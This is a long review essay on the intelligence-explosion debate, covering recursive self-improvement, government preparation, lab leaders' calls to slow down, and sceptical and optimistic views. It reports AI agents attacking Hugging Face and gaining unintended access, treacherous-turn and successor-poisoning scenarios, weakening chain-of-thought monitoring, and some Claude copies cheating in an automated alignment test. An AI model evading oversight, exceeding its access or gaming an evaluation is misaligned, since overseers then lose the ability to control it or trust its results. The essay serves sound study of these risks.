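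Developments since 2018 have made it less likely that continuous progress will give the public experience with weaker systems. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their AI research systems internally first, so capabilities could improve smoothly without people elsewhere in the economy seeing much of them. In 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about this for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The main reasons were competition and scarce compute, since chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. If those who expect companies to keep the models are right, the people competing to build stronger systems will have the most time to learn from weaker ones.

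### Three ways an intelligence explosion could cause harm

Carlsmith's argument covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves. Chan and colleagues, who include Bengio, Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describe a wider set of dangers. Fully automated research would accelerate under their central estimates, and they identify three ways this could do harm.

In the first channel, capability grows faster than society can adapt. This can cause harm even if no AI is misaligned, because threats can develop faster than defences. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. The mismatch is smaller in computer security, where defenders can also work at the speed of AI, though their organisations may still be slow to install fixes. The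 order of discoveries also matters, because a model that can help with biological weapons is more dangerous if it arrives before the safeguards against misuse.

The loss of oversight is the route to harm closest to MIRI's fears. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system that helps to train its successor could pass on its own aims, which Chan and colleagues call poisoning the successor. Developers could use other AI systems to monitor for this, but nobody yet knows how to make such oversight reliable.

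An intelligence explosion could also destroy the checks that people and institutions place on one another. Courts, rival parties, competing companies and foreign states can restrain an actor only while that actor cannot vastly out-think them all. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first. Within a country, leaders need officials and soldiers willing to carry out orders. If AI did that work, a much smaller group could seize power and keep it.

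Solving alignment would not close this last channel and could widen it, since a perfectly obedient system would serve whoever controlled it. Chan and colleagues do not treat any of the three as certain. AI systems may become superhuman in a few fields long before they become superhuman in general, and even then, experiments, supply chains and regulation may slow their effects. If capabilities spread to many actors, the balance between them could be preserved. AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions respond.

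### What governments could do in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an explosion starts, because they expect one to move faster than normal policymaking. Their first priority is to get governments better information, since much of the evidence exists only inside a few companies. Current reporting laws either do not cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Governments could require standard figures on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They could also place independent inspectors inside the companies, as the United States does with nuclear power plants and large banks.

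Chan and colleagues' second priority is to be able to steer and slow the process. Possible measures include limits on how fast capabilities may increase, ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and isolated networks for the riskiest tests. Governments could also use prizes, tax incentives or allocations of compute to direct more effort towards safety and neglected diseases. For cooperation between countries, they propose sharing information about incidents, researching ways to verify agreements, and running war games. They acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. Badly designed controls could therefore cause the concentration of power they were meant to prevent.

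The third priority is adaptation, which includes emergency plans for a loss of control or mass unemployment, medical defences against engineered diseases, and legal limits on how governments use AI. It also includes giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI tools for detecting and contesting abuses.

Visibility has the widest support of these measures. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, but they disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines" that trigger a response. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so this is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Visibility is still a sensible first step, because governments need to be able to measure something before they can enforce a limit on it.

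### Two warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of two competing research efforts called for a slower pace. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime. Based on internal results, he now strongly expects that progress can continue into recursive self-improvement. He argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses people in enough of them.

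Pachocki sees the core problem of AI research as getting a system to try to do the right thing by human standards, including in situations that its training did not cover. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the essay, Pachocki says that this method is becoming less effective. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but that broader interventions are required. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

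His plan ultimately depends on AI systems that can do alignment research. OpenAI therefore prioritizes this work, and recursive self-improvement, over improving its models at mathematics. Mowshowitz objects that an automated alignment researcher and an automated AI researcher need very similar skills, so building one brings the other closer. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use near-human AI to make superhuman AI safe. The approach can work only if the developer uses the new research capacity for safety and can check the results, and competition makes both harder.

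Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more hopeful about the benefits and gives a more detailed plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that two things changed his mind about speed. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

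The plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic has committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

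Amodei does not propose to halt training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and says that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes that if researchers had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI would reply that lessons from these models may not carry over to a system that people can no longer correct. Amodei's argument requires only some of the lessons to carry over, but he gives no measure of how much a year would achieve.

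*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments choose, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint has force, since Amodei's case for continuing to develop AI at all depends on the belief that a safe path exists.

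Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving later models (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The effect depends on how long one AI system takes to produce a better one. If that takes three months, the rule adds at most about 15% to the time. If it ever fell to a few days, the 14-day delay would become the main limit on speed. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence at any given time.

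### Warning while racing

These companies are building systems that their own leaders describe as dangerous. The Future of Life Institute makes this criticism most directly in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which reports a statement whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of the AI company xAI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement is its competitive advantage. The institute also says Anthropic abandoned promises to pause unsafe development and withheld support from a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions.

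Some of the criticism of AI labs comes from people who have worked at them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

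In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rahulxyz (2026) points out that company leaders signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up, and advises readers to ignore what the companies say about risk altogether. That goes too far, because a warning can be both sincere and convenient, and Bengio and Hinton give similar warnings without running an AI company.

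The companies answer that if one of them stopped alone, it would only hand the lead to others. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argues that a successful company can lead others to adopt safer practices, since competitors copy whatever attracts good staff. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. OpenAI has said that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported in June. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees at several companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

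The reply is a fair defence against the demand that one company stop for good while its competitors continue, but it is a much weaker defence of opposing rules that would bind them all. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores says OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the paper in which Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider independent evaluations. A company can also delay some work without losing its position. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack and still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

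China is the harder case, because American law cannot bind Chinese developers. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, but also says they have a substantial lead in compute. With a larger lead, they could spend more time on safety and still stay ahead. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on exports to China while negotiating on safety. By November, the White House had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

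## The view that AI will spread slowly, without an intelligence explosion

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion believe that AI research cannot accelerate very far, that society will feel the effects only gradually, or both. If either belief is right, speed limits on AI research would matter much less. Few sceptics think AI is about to stop improving, and many expect it to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades.

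The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean trivial. They reject a fast takeoff but do not try to predict what happens once AI is far more advanced than it is today.

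### From better models to a changed economy

The argument for slow spread separates progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from how people use those products. A developer can improve a language model in months, but someone must then turn it into a tool for a particular job, and users must learn when to trust it. In a keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes a further stage in which firms, professions and laws reorganise around the technology. He thinks this stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering.

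Electricity is one example of how slowly a new technology's benefits can arrive. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early figures for AI showed a similar gap between access and use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old and describe much weaker AI than today's.

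Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect sepsis. Such errors are hard to find in a complex model before people depend on it, so hospitals and regulators have reason to move slowly. The risk of harm also slows learning from experience. The program AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took over two decades because they practiced on real roads.

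Narayanan's team has tried to measure what holds AI agents back. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, and nearly useless if any task may fail without warning. Its score on standard tests is the same in both cases. The team therefore measured whether agents behave consistently, cope with small changes, recognise their own failures and avoid irreversible damage. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

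This is good evidence that hospitals, courts and banks will not hand over important decisions overnight, but it is weaker evidence about the places that matter most for a catastrophe. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, with no customers to persuade and few rules to follow. Criminals can move quickly too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, and they base their argument about misuse on other grounds.

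### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable, and the relevant contest is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

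In chess, a human working with a chess program adds almost nothing, because fast calculation decides the game. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to be like this. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Much of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance, which greater intelligence cannot remove. Narayanan compares this to the weather, which nobody will ever predict precisely a year ahead.

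Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had never claimed it did. They count training, data and tools as part of human performance, so it keeps rising. This answers Alexander's objection but makes their view less reassuring. If the tools include the best AI, a human team can always match that AI by copying its answer, and the team may no longer understand or control what it approves.

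Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with MIRI about where to intervene. MIRI concentrates on a system's aims because it doubts that people can keep a highly capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing capable systems from gaining that power. An operator can give an agent only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They expect market pressure to favour such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

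Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important decisions. This answers the worry about machines that take orders too literally, but not the treacherous turn, because a system planning one would pass these early trials. They treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect lies, and keep defences outside the system in case it deceives them anyway.

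When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they gained access that nobody had meant to give them, even though OpenAI had more experience of controlling AI than almost any other company. OpenAI's pause afterwards was the kind of response to an early failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the episode is hard to reconcile with their statement in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

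### Resilience instead of restriction

They therefore want governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they oppose nonproliferation, which limits who may have powerful AI. Against biological weapons, resilience would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Against cyberattacks, it would include paying people to find security flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids fix theirs. These defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

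The 2026 essay argues that restrictions on AI would also fail. Nuclear controls have partly worked because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI's main techniques are public, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. To restrict AI, a government would have to license models and control what researchers may publish, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat those controls. Software security is a more hopeful precedent. Automated tools that anyone can download have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years, yet they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders know their own systems better and can fix the flaws they find.

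If the sceptics are wrong, part of this policy would make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that spreading AI widely, for instance by releasing open models, would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing so cautiously and being ready to change course. To change course, governments would need to notice an acceleration in time to act. This is a strong reason for the reporting rules that Chan and colleagues propose, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency.

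### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss self-improvement only briefly, because they think obstacles outside the laboratory would limit its effects. The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the improvement itself would keep accelerating. His 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* addresses the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

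That claim usually relies on hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth doubles a quantity at regular intervals, but under hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before it, the quantity would double infinitely many times within two years. No real process can do this, so the claim must be that growth will roughly follow this pattern for long enough to take AI far beyond human abilities.

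Thorstad argues that growth rarely keeps accelerating for a long time, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence, and a story in which it could happen is not enough. He also gives reasons to expect that growth won't keep accelerating. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, the chip industry needed about eighteen times as many researchers to double the density of its chips as in the early 1970s. Progress also depends on several inputs at once, and the slowest can hold back the rest. Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, eventually constrain any process that runs on hardware.

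His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady improvement in chess, Go and weather forecasting. If intelligence behaves similarly, even explosive growth in hardware or software would produce only modest growth in intelligence. But this argument depends on how improvement is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each gain of 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. There is no agreed scale for intelligence that would settle which description is right.

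Thorstad applies these points to the best-known philosophical defences of the singularity, by Bostrom and by David Chalmers. Chalmers's argument assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its makers could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Thorstad finds too little support for this assumption. If ideas get harder to find, the same improvement in the designer may produce smaller and smaller improvements in the design.

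Thorstad is right that a long run of accelerating growth needs better evidence than its philosophical defenders have given. But a short burst could also be dangerous. If automated research made five years of progress in six months and then slowed to its old pace, Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth would prove correct, but governments would still have had only six months to respond. Genewein and colleagues share part of his caution. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and note that friction usually bends such growth into an S-shaped curve well before it approaches infinity. They add that nobody knows whether AI progress would level off just above human ability or far beyond it. The difficulty of finding ideas does not alone determine where that happens, because the number of AI researchers could grow as well.

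### Hanson and the machine in the basement

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that growth could become extraordinarily fast but doubts that it would be concentrated in one machine. He debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a small project might build an AI that improved itself until it could overpower the rest of the world. Hanson wanted to judge the question by the history of innovation, in which he saw many small improvements made by many people, who sell and copy them and build on one another's work.

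To show how odd the claim was, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools were so good at improving one another that it expected to outgrow the world economy. He asked what could persuade an investor to believe this. The nearest real case he found was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose group in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and other tools, partly to get better at making tools. The inventions were brilliant, but the group did not get far ahead of everyone else, because its tools could improve only a small part of what it needed. A self-improving AI would likewise depend on chips, data, money and knowledge produced by others, so it should gain more by trading with the world than by trying to advance alone.

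Hanson divided human history into eras of foraging, farming and industry, each with much faster growth than the last. If another transition followed the same pattern, the world economy, which then doubled about every fifteen years, would double in a week to a month. He thought computer emulations of human brains were a likely cause. This is far faster than the takeoff that Christiano calls slow. Hanson still belongs among the sceptics because he expects the whole economy to accelerate together, with many competitors and no single winner.

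Yudkowsky's main reply was that human intelligence had once given a single species such an advantage, and that an AI could improve the process that made it intelligent. In 2017 he also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a single, fairly simple design from one company that surpassed all human Go players without studying human games. Hanson answered that success at one narrow game is weak evidence of how many separate advances general intelligence requires.

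Events since then give each of them some support. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's belief that accumulated knowledge matters more than one clever design. Genewein and colleagues also find that most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Several companies are close to the frontier, and their rivals copy them within months. But a handful of companies now build general systems that do the work of many specialised ones, and they can keep their best models for internal research. A short lead also matters more as progress speeds up. If research ran ten times faster, a company six months ahead would have a lead worth five years of progress at the old rate.

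### An explosion of institutions

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas describe intelligence as social and question whether it belongs to single minds at all. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to new ways of thinking together, through larger groups, language, writing and institutions, rather than to better individual brains. They see the same pattern inside current AI, where models trained to reason at length produce something like a debate, in which different lines of thought question and correct one another.

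They therefore expect AI to grow as a city does, through huge numbers of specialised AI agents and people working in shifting combinations. To be safe, such a society would need institutions with defined roles and checks and balances, so that some AI systems could oversee others, because making each model obey its user would not be enough.

They do predict an intelligence explosion and reject only the picture of a single godlike mind. Intelligence can be social and still grow quickly, because a company can copy trained agents in minutes, whereas human institutions grow only as fast as people can be born, educated and persuaded to cooperate. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, and a collective that outperformed the largest human organisations would meet their definition of superintelligence. Checks and balances might make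 such a collective safer than a single system, provided that its members fail in different ways, but thousands of copies of one model would tend to share the same faults.

### What 2026 has changed

Some sceptical arguments depend on what AI could do at the time of writing. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi (2025) observes that sixty years after Good described an intelligence explosion, nobody has seen a machine improve itself in a sustained way. People had designed every major advance in AI from 2023 to 2025, and attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after one or two rounds. El Louadi adds that AI progress has been smooth, with no sudden acceleration, and that each gain takes more resources than the last.

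People no longer supply all the improvement in AI. AI already does a sizeable share of Anthropic's research under only light supervision. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates the company made two years of progress in one, mostly because of help from AI, though Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence. The sixty years without an intelligence explosion were never strong evidence against one, because an explosion needs AI that can do AI research, and no such AI existed for nearly all of that time.

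El Louadi's charts are weaker evidence than they look. He calculated the smooth curve by feeding the growth of training compute into a known formula rather than plotting test results, so it could not have shown a sudden change even if one had occurred. The evidence of rising costs compares growing research budgets with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. His observation that no AI system has yet built a better successor without people still holds, though.

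Narayanan and Kapoor have adjusted their position as AI has improved. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something such as self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that it would lead automatically to superintelligence. A laboratory might call it self-improvement when a model proposes many small changes and keeps those that pass a test, a process researchers have automated for years. Replacing the creativity of everyone who works on AI would be a far greater achievement. Even then, new medicines would need clinical trials that can last ten to fifteen years.

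He expects AI to advance fastest where a computer can check the answer, and he said in July that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Mathematical results from the following months make the July claim hard to maintain. AI systems proved the Navier–Stokes result and, as Genewein and colleagues note, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. But a computer can check a proof, and much of AI research consists of something harder to check, which is deciding which question is worth months of work.

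Narayanan and Kapoor helped to test that ability directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), leading AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of compute and six days. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the study, reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day, often after testing them on poor data. They spent less than half of their budget for using AI models, and when their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats and carried on. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, that the judges knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach,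 and that their own position in the debate is already known.

If such weaknesses last, they will limit the whole process. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering. If AI did that third a hundred times faster and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only about 1.5 times faster. He expects something similar in AI research. Responding to Anthropic's figures on automation, he predicts that companies will give AI every task they can specify clearly, while people do the hard-to-define work that connects those tasks. Even automating 100% of the tasks would then cause no sudden jump. This is plausible for now, but it assumes that AI will not learn to do the connecting work too. He also allows that agents may soon overcome the weaknesses his study found.

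He also thinks this human bottleneck keeps people in control, because it gives them regular chances to see what AI systems are doing and to intervene. He accepts that "full" self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it, could end that control, and he considers it a better target for regulation than compute. Amodei, who expects much faster progress, wants a legal speed limit to keep people in control.

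## The view that a good outcome is likely and delay is costly

Some people think AI may soon become far more capable than humans and still expect this to go well. They claim that the benefits would be very large and that people will probably keep AI systems under control. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the best-known account of the benefits, but according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and now wants limits on the speed of development.

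### How AI could compress a century of biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can use a computer as a remote employee would and work alone on tasks that take weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in five to ten years.

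Amodei doubts that such a system would transform the world within days, but he also doubts that it would change little. More intelligence helps little in a field that is short of something else, just as more pilots add almost nothing to an air force that is short of planes. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way. Cells and chemical reactions can only go so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where existing accelerators can't test all the theories. Some systems are so chaotic that even a superb forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible now. Laws and habits restrict what people may do, and some things are physically impossible. He expects intelligence to get around some of these limits over time, for instance by replacing a slow animal experiment with a faster test on cells.

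Amodei, a former biologist, imagines AI working as a biologist, planning experiments, directing robots or human assistants and inventing new methods. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, because the same few people often make several and many come from small projects that nobody thought promising. Some also come later than they could have. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Most of these discoveries are independent, so many AI researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei therefore guesses that AI could make them ten times as often, which would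 fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century's progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei argues that trials on people don't rule this out. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked very well, in nine months. If each new drug took about a year and companies tested many at once, a decade would be enough for radical change.

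Amodei's forecasts include the prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, a fall of at least 95% in cancer, and a human lifespan of 150 years. The last two go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and another century at that pace would cut them by 87%. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died. Doubling it again would require slowing ageing. Nobody could confirm within ten years that a treatment lets people live to 150, so researchers would have to rely on biological markers of ageing, and Amodei says they still need reliable ones. Genewein and colleagues caution that even a superintelligence might not cure ageing.

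The central estimate depends on talent being the main shortage, which seems more certain in hindsight than it is. CRISPR seems overdue because people forget all the other clues that led nowhere. A cleverer researcher would choose better among such clues, but would still need experiments to find out which were worth following. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software, whereas progress in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. Amodei also describes only the case in which "everything goes right", so his essay does not show how likely that is.

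Results so far fit his list of limits. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had already won its creators a Nobel Prize when he wrote. Since then, the most striking advances have come in mathematics and computing. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the speed-ups quantum computers can offer, faster methods of multiplying matrices, and better circuits for chips. Their medical example is a system in which AI agents compete to propose new uses for existing drugs. This can shorten the search for a treatment, but doctors must still give the drug to patients and wait to see whether it helps.

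### The argument that AI is easy to control

People who lost control of the AI would get none of these benefits. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think losing control is very unlikely. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, and Pope has since put the risk of "pure AI doom" below 1%, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

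Some proponents of this view compare training an AI to raising a child or training a pet. Parents cannot see which of a child's 86 billion neurons are firing, let alone adjust them, so they rely on example, reward and punishment. Most children still grow up reasonably considerate. AI developers have far better tools, because they can edit, copy and rerun a neural network at will and choose everything it experiences.

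Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, relies mainly on gradient descent, the standard training method. This method calculates how to change every number in the network to improve its score, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. Belrose argues that a secret plan to kill people could hardly survive this process. The plan would not improve the score, and training favours the simplest network that scores well, so it would tend to remove the plan. Belrose cites the brain's reward system as a precedent, because it reliably gives people empathy and parental instincts even though its rules are simple enough to fit in the genome. Developers can use much more detailed rewards.

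Language models have made this view more popular. In 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI could learn what people value, and models have since learned much of this from human writing. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. But, as MIRI argues, a system can understand human values without sharing them.

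Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) grants that developers have full access to the network but points out that they understand little of it. Aircraft designers can soon find out why a plane tends to pitch left in thin air, but a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work. Developers can therefore train away a measurable fault without knowing what else they have changed.

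Gradient descent responds only to the score, and a system preparing a treacherous turn gets a perfect score in training. Hubinger (2025) observes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that training on results then no longer puts any pressure on the system's aims. Belrose's argument works only if keeping up the pretence makes the network more complicated or wastes capacity that an honest system could use. That may be true, but access to the network's weights does not show that it is.

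Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and he would probably choose the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of the median person. But he thinks developers have so far faced only the easy version of alignment, in which people can still read what a model has done and tell whether it was wrong. He worries that once models are smarter than their overseers, nobody will have a reliable answer to train them towards.

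He is most concerned about training AI on long projects in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards a system for gathering money and influence, and could turn it into an agent with lasting goals of its own. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%. By late 2025 companies had done little training of this kind, so the good behaviour of their models was weak evidence about its risks.

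Even if a technical solution exists, some people may not use it. Byrnes expects some to build AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal because they share that goal, because they think it wrong to create servile minds, or just to see what happens. For the risk to be as low as 1%, the methods must work, and either nearly everyone must use them or the rest of the world must be able to contain the exceptions. Byrnes adds that much of the evidence comes from language models, which stay the same between tests, whereas a system that learned continually, as a brain does, would change. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the risk depends greatly on effort. According to Transformer, he believes that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%.

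### Whether AI can do the safety research

If the hard version of the problem is still to come, AI might help to solve it. In 2023 the alignment researcher Jan Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that judging work is often easier than producing it, and that this holds for alignment research. People could then let AI do much of the research and check the results. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after he joined Anthropic, Leike (2026) argues that people need a system they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research, and do not need to align a superintelligence themselves. Because the system would work at their level, they could read and understand what it did. If people can solve the problem, so can such a system, and its owners could run many copies.

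Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early test of finding better ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance the training closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked well on mathematics and moderately well on coding, but it brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models. Some of the copies also cheated, including one that ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose the most common answer.

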